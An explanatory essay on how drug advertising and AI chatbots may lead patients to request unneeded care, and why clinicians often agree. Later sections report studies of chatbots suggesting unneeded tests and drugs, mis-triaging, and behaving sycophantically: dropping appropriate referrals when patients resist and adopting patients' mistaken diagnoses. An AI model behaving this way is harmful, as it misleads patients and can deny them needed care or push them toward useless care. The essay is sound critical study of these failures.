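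Most broadband came through a telephone network laid out in the 1930s, and the signal weakened with distance from the local exchange. Amaral-Garcia and colleagues found 1,209 pairs of adjoining neighbourhoods served by different exchanges, where one neighbourhood was close to its exchange and the other was further from its own. The mothers in each pair were similar, and 97.5% of them used the same hospitals. But from about 2005, those in the neighbourhood closer to its exchange had much faster internet.

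From then on, the caesarean rate rose by 0.52 percentage points more in the closer neighbourhoods, an increase of 2.5%. Among first-time mothers the difference was 1.36 points, or 6%, and it was concentrated in poorer and less educated areas. The researchers detected no change in the health of mothers or babies, although some outcomes, such as stillbirth, are so rare that the study could have missed a modest effect. Broadband's effect on the caesarean rate was probably larger than these figures, because many homes further from the exchange also had some kind of connection.

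Amaral-Garcia and colleagues argue that women learned about caesareans online and then chose them, but they had no data on what the women read or asked for. They point out that planned caesareans increased significantly while emergency ones did not. That pattern holds for mothers as a whole but is weaker for first-time mothers, who drove the overall increase. Their planned caesareans rose by only about half a point, so most of the 1.36-point rise must have come from operations that hospitals recorded as emergencies. Some women may have asked for a caesarean after labour started, or chance may have inflated the 1.36-point figure.

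It is also hard to say whether the extra operations were unnecessary. They cost the NHS about £6.5 million a year and brought no measurable medical benefit. But some women would rather have a planned operation than risk a long labour, and that preference counts towards *b*. The hospital records did not show how frightened the women were beforehand or how satisfied afterwards.

The effect was small compared with the 3.6-point rise in England's caesarean rate over the same period. NPEU's *International comparison of caesarean birth rates, 2020* describes another marked rise in England since 2019, not seen in other countries. Those countries also have the internet and chatbots, so neither is likely to be the main cause.

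### American rules on drug advertising

American officials are now trying to reverse much of the 1997 change. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in 2025 that he believed drug advertising had contributed to overmedication and inflated costs, Chorniy reports. The FDA planned a rule on drug advertisements for 2026, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The agency wants to end "adequate provision", which allows a commercial to describe only the main risks and send viewers elsewhere for the rest. Experts told RAPS that this could amount to a ban, because describing every risk on air would take too long and cost too much.

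Coats (2026) reported in *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio* that the FDA classed the plan as "economically significant" in July 2026. That month, the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned for an outright ban and argued in its newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* that better regulation could not adequately reduce the harms. Opponents of the plan include Zywicki (2026), who wrote *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*.

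Sinkinson and Starc's simulation suggests that a ban on drug commercials might mostly reduce prescriptions for unadvertised statins, many of them generics. Sales of the heavily advertised statin Crestor barely changed in the simulation, because the loss of its own commercials cancelled out the benefit of its rivals losing theirs. A ban on antidepressant or statin commercials would therefore probably prevent some useful treatment as well as wasteful treatment.

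Restrictions on drug companies' commercials would not cover a chatbot's own recommendations, though they might cover an advertisement that a company places in the chatbot.

### How AI advice compares with advertising

Tegaserod had three advantages that could explain why its campaign worked. It treated symptoms people could recognise in themselves, patients could get it without seeing a specialist, and no other drug was approved in Canada for the same condition. Etanercept required a specialist, and mometasone had several rivals. But this explanation rests on only three drugs, and statins don't fit it well. High cholesterol has no noticeable symptoms, and statins compete with one another, yet advertising still brought in new patients.

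AI has a clear advantage over commercials in recognising symptoms because it starts with the person's description of the problem. A commercial works only if the right person happens to see it and recognises their own problem. With a chatbot, the man with the sore back can learn about MRI scans without having heard of them. He may also ask the day before his appointment, by which time he might have forgotten a commercial he saw last month.

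Many viewers of a drug commercial go little further than looking for information, which people who consult a chatbot have already started doing. Eisenberg, Singh and Sood (2022), in *Association of Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs With Consumer Health-Related Intentions*, randomly assigned 2,874 adults at risk of heart disease to watch five minutes of commercials for either heart drugs or other products. Those who saw the drug commercials were somewhat more likely to say they would look the drugs up online, but not significantly more likely to say they would ask a doctor. The increase in plans to search was itself less certain after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. But commercials also reach people who weren't thinking about their health, so they may bring in more new patients, while AI changes what existing patients ask for.

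A chatbot doesn't usually make care easier to get, and a scan still takes more steps than a prescription. If these steps matter as much as Law and colleagues suspect, AI should increase the use of antibiotics and simple blood tests more than scans or specialist treatment. Online clinics may make some drugs easier to get. In *Medical Students and Clinicians’ Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, Willis, Tham and colleagues (2026) found that respondents who saw patients both online and in person reported more requests for weight-loss drugs than those who worked only in person. This is weak evidence because 85 of the 98 respondents were medical students.

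AI chatbots probably do less than drug advertising to move patients from one brand to another, because a drug company wants to sell its own brand, while a chatbot may describe several drugs, including generics. A chatbot could still increase treatment overall, as statin commercials did. It could also advise against treatment, which a manufacturer has little reason to do.

Chatbots also discuss care that companies rarely promote. In the 2006 debate, Mansfield noted that companies mostly advertise expensive new drugs for long-term use, and Kravitz complained that they don't advertise the older drugs that people most underuse. A chatbot can suggest a cheap antibiotic for a cough, but it can also prompt someone who has had a heart attack to ask whether to take aspirin.

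## Why do clinicians agree to care they think is unneeded?

A patient who hears about a treatment from a commercial or a chatbot still needs a clinician to agree to it. Under the rule from the first section, she agrees when *b* (the net benefit to the patient) plus *r* (the burden of refusing) is above zero. Refusing can take time, start an argument, earn her a poor rating or leave her worrying that she has missed something serious.

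### A worked example

Suppose the coughing woman's GP could measure all of this in minutes of her own time (the figures are illustrative). The GP thinks an antibiotic would do slightly more harm than good, and she would give up four minutes to spare the patient from it, so *b* = −4.

| What refusing would cost the GP | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Explaining why | 2 |
| Having a disagreement | 1.5 |
| Risking a poor rating | 0.5 |
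| Worrying about a missed pneumonia | 1 |
| Total (*r*) | 5 |

Since *b* + *r* is 1, she prescribes a drug that she thinks the patient would be better off without. None of the four drawbacks of refusing would have been enough by itself. If the woman were happy to hear that her cough will clear up, refusing would not lead to a disagreement or a poor rating, so *r* would fall to 3 and the GP would refuse. The man with the sore back is less likely to get his MRI scan. It costs far more than a course of antibiotics, so *b* might be −10, and the GP would still refuse if *r* were 5.

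The GP also has to guess whether the woman wants an antibiotic at all. If she doesn't, there is nothing to explain or argue about, and only the worry about pneumonia remains. If *q* is the probability, in the GP's mind, that the woman wants one, then

*r* = 1 + 4*q*,

and the GP prescribes when *q* is above three quarters. A GP who is 80% sure will therefore prescribe, and even if her estimates are accurate, one such patient in five didn't want the drug. She could find out by asking.

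### What clinicians think patients want

Cockburn and Pit (1997) studied 22 GPs in Newcastle, Australia, and 336 of their patients with new conditions. The odds of a prescription were about three times as high when the patient expected medication, but about ten times as high when the GP thought the patient expected it. *The effect of a GP's perception of a patient request for antibiotics*, a recent audit in 18 European countries, found that the odds of an antibiotic prescription were 4.4 times as high when the GP perceived a request, even after adjusting for symptoms, examination findings and test results.

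A GP who has already decided to prescribe may be more likely to believe that the patient wanted a prescription, which would produce the same pattern. Experiments avoid this problem by fixing the patient's expectation in advance. Wang, Cantarelli and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations do matter*, gave 1,436 hospital doctors in Tuscany two versions of a written case and asked in which they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics. The versions differed in what the patient expected, how uncertain the diagnosis was and how the doctor had prescribed before. Patients' expectations affected the doctors' choices. *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics after precautionary prescribing* cites several studies that also found a causal effect. However, a written case is a poor guide to how large the effect is with a real patient.

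Clinicians sometimes miss that a patient wants treatment and sometimes wrongly assume that one does. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* covered adults with a cough in 14 primary care networks. About 45% of the patients expected antibiotics, 41% hoped for them and 10% asked for them, while clinicians thought that 31% wanted them. The published agreement statistics imply that clinicians recognised slightly under half of the patients who expected antibiotics, and that nearly a third of the patients they thought wanted antibiotics had not expected any.

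Patients who expected, hoped for or asked for antibiotics had similar symptoms to other patients and recovered similarly, so their wishes should have had little effect on *b*. Yet the odds of a prescription were about 12 times as high when the clinician thought the patient wanted antibiotics.

Perceived pressure can't explain all the antibiotic prescriptions, though. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 1,464 patients but thought only 840 wanted them, so at least 624 of the prescriptions (43%) went to patients who, as far as the clinician could tell, didn't want them.

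Doctors may also mistake a patient's faith in a drug for a demand for it. *Parents’ expectations for the management of pediatric diarrhea in the clinical setting* reports interviews with 36 parents and 18 doctors at three hospitals in Bangladesh. Most of the parents thought antibiotics were better than other medicines, but most did not expect their child to get any. Some of the doctors assumed that all parents expected antibiotics. *Revisiting patient expectations and experiences of antibiotics* recommends that prescribers ask patients what they expect instead of guessing.

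### When a diagnosis sounds like a request

Only a tenth of the cough patients asked for antibiotics, so clinicians must usually have inferred the wish from something other than a request. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of visits line by line, think clinicians infer it partly from how people describe the problem. *How communication affects prescription decisions in consultations for acute illness in children* sets out a classification of these descriptions that Stivers developed from paediatric visits. A parent can describe only symptoms ("he's been coughing since Sunday") or offer a candidate diagnosis ("I think it's strep throat"). Some parents describe symptoms in a way that implies a diagnosis, and others mention a diagnosis only as background.

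Parents rarely ask for antibiotics outright, according to *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children*. But when a parent suggests a diagnosis, or even uses a phrase like "chesty cough", clinicians may assume the parent expects antibiotics. Stivers found that clinicians can interpret a parent's resistance to a treatment plan the same way. In paediatric studies by Mangione-Smith and others, what clinicians thought parents expected predicted prescribing, but parents' actual expectations did not.

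A parent who says "I think it's strep throat" may instead be trying only to justify the visit. Several studies in the review found that parents try to show that their child is ill enough to need a doctor.

It is less clear that suggesting a diagnosis leads clinicians to prescribe more antibiotics. *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication* found no such link in British consultations, and neither did the study of family physicians in the first section. But if the misunderstanding is common, AI could make it more common. A woman who would once have described only her cough may now also suggest a diagnosis from a chatbot, and sound more demanding than she is.

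### Whether refusing costs satisfaction

Doctors commonly believe that patients resent a refusal. In *Between Patient Pressure and Professional Responsibility*, a survey of about 180 physicians, 64% said their patients express dissatisfaction when they don't get antibiotics. Although 87% said they do not yield to pressure from patients, few doctors would find it easy to admit that they do.

American doctors have practical reasons to care about patients' ratings. The ratings help to rank health systems, determine reimbursement and set financial incentives for clinicians, according to *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024).

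Ratings tend to be higher when patients get antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes research on more than 12,000 online visits for children with respiratory infections. It reports that doctors who prescribed an antibiotic were over three times as likely to get five stars, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of five-star ratings was 93.4% with an antibiotic and 80.8% without.

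Kambam and colleagues found a smaller gap at an American online practice that trains its clinicians to explain why a patient doesn't need antibiotics. They analysed 47,695 rated visits by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection.

| What the patient received | Visits | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another drug only | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
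| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

At this practice, about 92 in 100 patients who got no prescription gave their doctor five stars. Only two or three in 100 gave one star, but that was about 17 times the rate among patients who got an antibiotic. A doctor may well remember those few unhappy patients better than the many satisfied ones.

The training may explain why the gap was 5 points here and nearly 13 in the study of children. This is uncertain because Kambam and colleagues had no untrained clinicians for comparison, and they studied adults, at a later date, with only two diagnoses. Prescribing another drug closed about 60% of the remaining gap. Most of these drugs were for symptom relief, such as cough medicines and nasal sprays. Some patients will have benefited, but a doctor who prescribes one only to avoid disappointing the patient has replaced one unneeded drug with another,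 though probably a safer one.

Averages like these probably understate how much less satisfied patients are when they strongly want the drug and are refused it. Many of the patients who left without the drug may not have wanted it, and doctors can choose to refuse the people they expect to take it well. In the study of adults with a cough, only patients who had hoped for antibiotics and not received them were less satisfied.

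Refusals seem to do little harm to a whole practice's reputation. Ashworth and colleagues (2016) compared English practices and found that patients were less satisfied where GPs prescribed fewer antibiotics, but those practices may have differed in other ways. *Associations Between Declining Antibiotic Use in Primary Care in Scotland* (Guthrie, Malcolm and colleagues, 2022) instead followed practices over time. Antibiotic prescriptions in Scotland fell by about 15% between 2012 and 2018, and by 30% in the quarter of practices that cut most. Across 855 practices, the size of the cut had no detectable effect on satisfaction. Even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error, satisfaction in a practice that cut by that much would have been only about two thirds of a percentage point lower than in one that made no cut.

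The Scottish survey is better evidence than the English comparison, but it went to a random sample of everyone registered with a practice. A refusal can upset one patient without affecting what the other 6,000 people on the practice's list think of it. Few of the people sampled can have recently been refused an antibiotic, so the survey could easily have missed the annoyance of those who had.

### How far an explanation helps

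*Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a review, found that patients were less satisfied when they expected antibiotics and didn't get them, but also that information and reassurance were associated with high satisfaction. *Low Request of Antibiotics from Patients with Respiratory Tract Infections* says that there is compelling evidence that withholding antibiotics does not affect satisfaction, and that poor communication matters more. The review supports the second claim better than the first, which is too strong given the gap that remained among trained clinicians.

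GPs who prescribe few antibiotics seem to rely on explaining their decision and acknowledging that the patient is suffering. In the interviews for *General practitioners' accounts of negotiating antibiotic prescribing decisions with patients*, they talked about this more than high prescribers, who talked more about writing a prescription when they sensed that the patient expected one.

If explanations work, extra time should help most when the doctor refuses. CIDRAP reported this pattern in the online visits for children, where longer visits raised ratings only when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues looked for the same pattern but found that an extra minute improved ratings about equally whatever the patient received. This might only mean that people like doctors who don't hurry them.

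*Qualitative interview study of parents' perspectives, concerns and experiences* reports that parents who had not explicitly said they wanted antibiotics usually found a visit without them more acceptable if the GP explained the decision or shared it with them. An AI-backed request is explicit, so the evidence that explanation helps is weakest for the requests that matter most here. The patient also has to believe the explanation. *The Impact of Health Information on the Internet on Health Care*, which reports a survey of American physicians from the early years of the web, notes that patients in managed care (insurance that limits which services it covers) tend to think doctors refuse requests to save money.

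Nearly all of this evidence is about antibiotics, and patients may well find it harder to be refused a scan. A GP who refuses an antibiotic can say that the illness will pass, but if she refuses the man an MRI, she is also asking him to live with not knowing what is wrong with his back.

### Time and tiredness

Refusing takes less extra time on average than many doctors think. I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018) reports on 13,438 online visits. After adjustment for other differences, visits ending without a prescription were only 20 seconds longer than those ending with an antibiotic. Visits ending with some other drug were 67 seconds longer, so prescribing another drug, which preserved most of the ratings at Kambam's practice, may be the slowest option.

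The 20 seconds is again an average that includes many patients who were probably content to leave with nothing, and difficult visits can take far longer. In *General practitioners' perspectives on treatment decisions and interprofessional care for women*, a GP described patients with urinary infections who still insist on an antibiotic after a two-minute explanation. The GP said that nobody can spend 10 or 20 minutes on the discussion when emergencies are waiting, and that prescribing is "much easier, much faster".

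Tiredness may make that discussion harder to face. Linder and colleagues (2014) compared antibiotic prescribing in each hour of a clinic session, using 21,867 visits for respiratory infections to 204 clinicians (*Ego depletion in the clinic*, The Hospitalist). About five more patients in every hundred received antibiotics at the end of a session than at the start (*If you want an antibiotic see your doctor later in the day*, Medical Xpress, 2014). Linder attributed this to decision fatigue, in which making one decision after another wears doctors down and they take the easier option.

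In the worked example, suppose that explaining a refusal feels like four minutes' work to a tired GP instead of two. She would then prescribe even to the woman who would have accepted a refusal without complaint, because *r* would be back to 5. But a GP could also prescribe this way because her clinic is running late, even if she isn't tired, and then a longer appointment would help more than a rest.

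Other prescriptions may also become more common later in the day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research by Philpot and colleagues in which opioid prescriptions for low back pain increased by the end of the day. Test orders seem to decrease instead. The 20 doctors in *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* tended to order more tests per patient in the first hour of the day than in the last, although the difference was clear for only a minority of them. Both patterns make sense if tired doctors do whatever takes least effort, since prescribing is easier than explaining why a drug isn't needed, and not thinking of a test is easier still. But once a patient has asked for a test, ordering it may be easier than refusing.

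### Fear of missing something

Defensive medicine is care that a clinician provides mainly to protect herself from blame, complaints or lawsuits. The chance that the coughing woman has pneumonia belongs in *b* because treating it would help her, but any extra weight the GP gives that chance to protect herself belongs in *r*. People may blame the GP for a missed pneumonia, but nobody is likely to trace a resistant infection back to one of her prescriptions.

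*Factors Influencing Inappropriate Use of Antibiotics in Infants under 3 Years* reports discussions with 25 paediatricians in the Spanish region of Murcia, who were more afraid of withholding an antibiotic from a child who might be severely ill than of prescribing one unnecessarily. In *Why do paediatricians prescribe antibiotics?*, Moro, Marchi and colleagues (2009) surveyed 633 paediatricians in northern Italy, and 56% named uncertainty about the diagnosis as the most frequent cause of inappropriate prescriptions. Neither result separates concern for the child from concern about blame. Doctors may also be more comfortable saying that they were being careful than that they gave in to a parent.

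Prescribing fewer antibiotics for respiratory infections carries a real but small risk. Guthrie and colleagues cite an estimate by Gulliford and colleagues that a practice prescribing 10% fewer would have about one more hospital admission for pneumonia a year, and one more for an abscess beside the tonsils every ten years. In Scotland, admissions for infection grew more slowly in the practices that cut antibiotics most than in those that made no cut. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the cuts prevented infections, because Guthrie and colleagues could not adjust for differences between patients.

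A request can make the fear worse even when it adds no clinical information. If the man with the sore back turns out to have a spinal tumour and nobody had mentioned a scan, his GP overlooked a rare disease. But if he had asked for an MRI, he will remember that she refused the test that would have found it.

Agreeing to a request just to be safe can also make the next one harder to refuse, because people who get better after a precautionary antibiotic may credit the drug, as *Recovery attributions and future expectations for antibiotics* points out.

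## What do chatbots tell patients to seek?

AI adds to the pressure on a GP only if it leads patients to want care they would not otherwise have asked for. A chatbot can do this by telling someone to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home, or by naming a test or drug they don't need. Naming a drug leads more directly to a request, but most audits cover only advice about whether to see a doctor, probably because it is easier to score.

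### Unneeded tests and drugs

Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) found in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* that ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, suggested at least one unneeded test in 92% of consultations and at least one inappropriate drug in 58%. Two standardised patients consulted the free version, ERNIE Bot 3.5, 384 times between December 2023 and April 2024. One described chest pain from unstable angina, a condition that can lead to a heart attack, and the other breathing trouble from asthma. In February 2025 the researchers ran the same cases 40 times each with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care doctors in Luohe, China.

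| | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 25% |
| At least one correct drug | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| At least one unneeded test | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 35% |
| At least one inappropriate drug | 57.8% | 67.5% | 60% | 20% |
| Tests per consultation | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Drugs per consultation | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 0.7 |

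The chatbots were far better than these doctors at diagnosing patients and naming an effective drug, so patients needed some of the extra care. But the chatbots nearly always recommended something else as well. *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* (Si and Chen, 2025) mentions antibiotics and CT scans for asthma, neither of which clinical guidelines support. The problem goes back at least to GPT-3.5, which suggested unneeded or harmful drugs in 23 of 27 consultations in August 2023 (*Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*).

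A consultation counted against the chatbot if even one item on its list was unneeded, so longer lists were more likely to count against it. Si and colleagues found that the proportion of recommended tests and drugs that were unneeded was similar for chatbots and doctors. That is plausible for drugs, since the chatbots recommended six to nine times as many as the doctors did. It is harder to reconcile with the results for tests, because ERNIE Bot recommended only about a tenth more than the doctors, yet its consultations were more than two and a half times as likely to include an unneeded one. Even if the proportions are similar, a long list matters to a patient deciding what to ask for, because each extra item is another possible request.

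These results are hard to apply to the woman with the cough. The researchers told ERNIE Bot to act as a doctor, and someone at home who only asks whether to worry may get a different answer. Also, angina and asthma both need treatment, so the cases can't show what a chatbot recommends when a patient is better off without treatment.

For identical symptoms, ERNIE Bot also suggested an average of 4.5 drugs and 3.3 tests to patients who said they were well off, compared with 3.7 drugs and 2.9 tests to those who said they were poor. Because cost is part of *b*, a shorter list may be reasonable for a poorer patient, but an inappropriate drug doesn't become useful because the patient can afford it. Older patients seemed to get more drugs too, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Gender and whether the patient lived in a city or the countryside made no clear difference.

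### Whether to see a doctor

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advised more urgent care than necessary in 65% of non-urgent cases and less urgent care than necessary in 52% of emergencies (Lin, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). These figures come from a study that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 60 cases, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three doctors decided how soon each patient needed care. The researchers then varied each case in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or having someone play down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers (Mount Sinai, 2026, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*).

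An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the study did not represent the way people actually use ChatGPT (Riddle, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The objection is partly valid for the emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. The test also required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions.

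Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 60 cases. In the original format, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergencies in 17% of answers. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, this rose to 50%. But all of the answers that underestimated the urgency in this second format told the patient to see someone the same day, which the scoring treated as too slow. This makes the 50% much less alarming, though a delay of a few hours can still matter in severe asthma.

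Across all 60 cases, the newer models' free answers were too urgent about 12% of the time and not urgent enough about 10% of the time, so they favoured extra care only slightly. The 65% for ChatGPT Health isn't directly comparable because it covers only non-urgent cases, where almost any mistake means recommending too much care.

The models recommended extra care more often when a case included measurements such as blood results. In those cases, their advice was too urgent more than twice as often as it was not urgent enough. In cases with symptoms alone, the two errors were about equally common. KFF found that many people upload their own medical information. These people may be getting the more cautious advice.

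*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on cases that reveal information in stages, as a patient might. At each stage, the right response was either to ask for more information, suggest home care, recommend a visit or urge immediate care. Each model received the patient's words alone, then the same words with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows results for five of the models and the average of all 11.

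| Model | Recommended a clinician without enough reason | Failed to recommend one when needed | Without enough reason (with instruction) | Failed when needed (with instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 23.3% | 56.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 28.8% | 48.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% | 6.2% | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 64.2% | 6.8% | 59.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 6.5% | 78.8% | 14.6% | 63.7% |
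| Average of all 11 | 40.7% | 30.8% | 48.6% | 14.1% |

Even two models from the same company can err in opposite directions, so whether "AI" recommends too much care depends on the model. Gemini Pro's results may be exaggerated because Hua and colleagues limited answers to roughly 225 words, which may have cut some off before they reached a recommendation. On average, the instruction more than halved the rate of missed care but led the models to recommend more unjustified visits.

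In at least half of those premature recommendations, the model should have asked a question first. This is a milder mistake than sending someone to a doctor unnecessarily, because the patient's answer might have shown that a visit was justified. But when home care was clearly the right advice, the models gave it only 55% of the time without the instruction and 45% with it. Their most common mistake in these cases was recommending a routine visit.

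*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found a similar trade-off in mental health. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies were more likely to recommend unnecessarily urgent care to other people. Like a GP who fears missing pneumonia, an AI company has an obvious reason to accept this trade-off, since a missed emergency is more likely to end up in the news than an unneeded appointment.

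Sending the woman with the cough to her GP creates a visit in which she might ask for an antibiotic, or the GP might wrongly assume she wants one, even though the advice itself doesn't give her the idea.

### What people conclude for themselves

Audits record what a chatbot wrote, but patients may leave something out of their questions or ignore part of the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

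Given the full scenarios, the models chose the right level of care 56% of the time on average. People using the same models chose correctly no more than about 44% of the time, no better than the control group. In every group, most wrong choices were for too little care. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference was not significant.

This is evidence against the idea that chatbots send many people to the doctor when an internet search would have left them at home. It is weaker evidence about what patients request, because Bean and colleagues asked people where they would go and what might be wrong, but not which tests or drugs they would want. The participants were also imagining an illness, and a frightened patient may read the same answer differently. According to Riddle, OpenAI objected that the study used an older version of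 ChatGPT and argued that it has since fixed some of the problems.

Participants also discarded many of the chatbots' suggestions and weren't good at choosing which to keep. The chatbots named an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct. If patients treat suggested tests the same way, a man who reads about four tests might ask his GP for one or two, and those may not be the sensible ones to request.

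Small differences in wording sometimes changed the advice completely. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain. The chatbot told the one who called it "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to hospital, and told the other to lie down in a dark room. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out information the model needed, a gap that doctors fill by asking questions.

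### Agreeing with the patient

Language models are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with what the user already believes or wants. This could lead to more care or less, depending on the patient.

In September 2026, Ratneswaran and colleagues presented a test in which chatbots recommended specialist care less often to reluctant patients. They created seven fictional patients with signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and ran 700 conversations with the five most widely used free chatbots. When the patient cooperated, the chatbots always recommended a specialist assessment. When the patient described the same medical facts but played down the symptoms and resisted a referral, the chatbots kept the recommendation in only 64% of conversations (epocrates, *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice*, 2026). The best chatbot kept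 it in 86% and the worst in 56%. The chatbots dropped it most often in the most severe cases, including patients at risk of falling asleep at the wheel.

The chatbots never overestimated the risk in this test, but the test could not detect unneeded referrals because all seven patients met the criteria for a sleep study. To detect them, the researchers would have needed to include a patient who slept well but insisted on a study.

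ChatGPT Health showed a similar weakness. Its odds of giving less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when someone in the case played down the symptoms, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*.

In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients who arrive convinced that they have a particular illness. They took 1,273 questions from American medical exams and had a model play the patient in each. In one version, the patient described the case evenly. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer and stressed whatever supported it, while still mentioning the rest. With the biased patient, accuracy fell from 82% to 74% for GPT-4o, from 73% to 66% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 64% to 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

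Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of the errors matched the patient's mistaken belief, and take this as a sign that the models were conforming to it. This is very weak evidence by itself, because each question had three wrong answers, so a third of random errors would match. The researchers had also deliberately given the patient the most plausible wrong answer. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence, though it could come from the slanted description of the symptoms as well as from the patient's insistence.

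*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a patient's beliefs separately from that of their symptoms. Simulated patients first described the whole case, then repeated a belief three times without adding any symptoms. When the belief was wrong but plausible, the nine models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 32% of conversations on average. The rates were lower for Claude Sonnet 5 (11%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (16%), the free models behind the two most popular chatbots in October 2026. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it and GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it in 3% of conversations. Gemma 3, an older model whose weights anyone can download, accepted it in half of conversations.

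GPT-5.6 Luna was less consistent than its 16% suggests, because it changed its leading diagnosis in 42% of those conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. Patients who merely expressed doubt generally led the models to change their diagnosis more often than most of those who named an illness. A change isn't always a mistake, since many cases were difficult and the first diagnosis may have been wrong. But a worried patient who keeps objecting could collect several possible diagnoses in a few minutes, and each may suggest a different test.

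A model's average rate of sycophancy also doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in any one conversation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. In longer exchanges, the odds of sycophancy were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson. Models may agree more readily to unwarranted requests for tests than for risky drugs. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models playing emergency doctors agreed to 44% of unwarranted requests for CT scans and 27% of those for opioids. The chatbot in the Chinese hospital trial was also less cautious about tests than about medicines.

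### From a worry to a named request

A man with a sore back could go from a vague worry to requesting an MRI even if a chatbot tells him nothing false. Suppose he asks whether a slipped disc could be pressing on a nerve, without describing his symptoms. Bean and colleagues noticed that closed questions like this limit what a chatbot can answer. The reply will probably be about discs and nerves, and may mention that an MRI would show them.

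The chatbot may also tell him that most back pain gets better within weeks. He objects that his feels worse. His objection includes no information about whether his legs are numb or weak, but it may still shift the chatbot's answer, as objections often did in Manoranjan's experiment. He then asks what to say to his GP, and the chatbot writes him a polite sentence that mentions an MRI. The expected benefit of the scan, *b*, hasn't changed, but he now has a specific request and a reason to be disappointed if the GP refuses, so *r* is higher.

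None of these researchers followed a real patient through the whole sequence. The chatbot could also have interrupted those steps at the start by asking about his legs. In *CARE-Bench*, however, the models asked for missing information in only 19% of the cases that called for it, or 34% when instructed to be safe.

If the man had hoped to avoid the doctor, he might have asked whether the pain would go away by itself, and the chatbot might have agreed too. Sycophancy could therefore leave the total amount of care unchanged but match it less well to people's needs, so that a sleepy driver misses his sleep study and a man with an ordinary backache gets a scan.

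## How does a chatbot's answer reach the consultation, and what do clinicians report?

A chatbot's answer puts pressure on a clinician only when the patient acts on it. Some patients ask for the test or drug the chatbot named. Others bring questions it drafted, present its answer as a second opinion, or use it to check what the clinician has just told them. Much of the evidence about these visits comes from cases that doctors and patients have described to journalists, which can show how the pressure works but not how common it is.

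### Asking for a named test

In *When Patients Arrive with Answers* (2025), Sundar, a family doctor in Washington State, describes a dizzy patient who told him, "It's not vertigo, but more like a presyncope feeling." She meant she felt about to faint, not that the room was spinning. She then suggested a tilt table test, which tips the patient upright while staff monitor her heart rate and blood pressure. When Sundar asked whether she worked in healthcare, she said ChatGPT had recommended the test.

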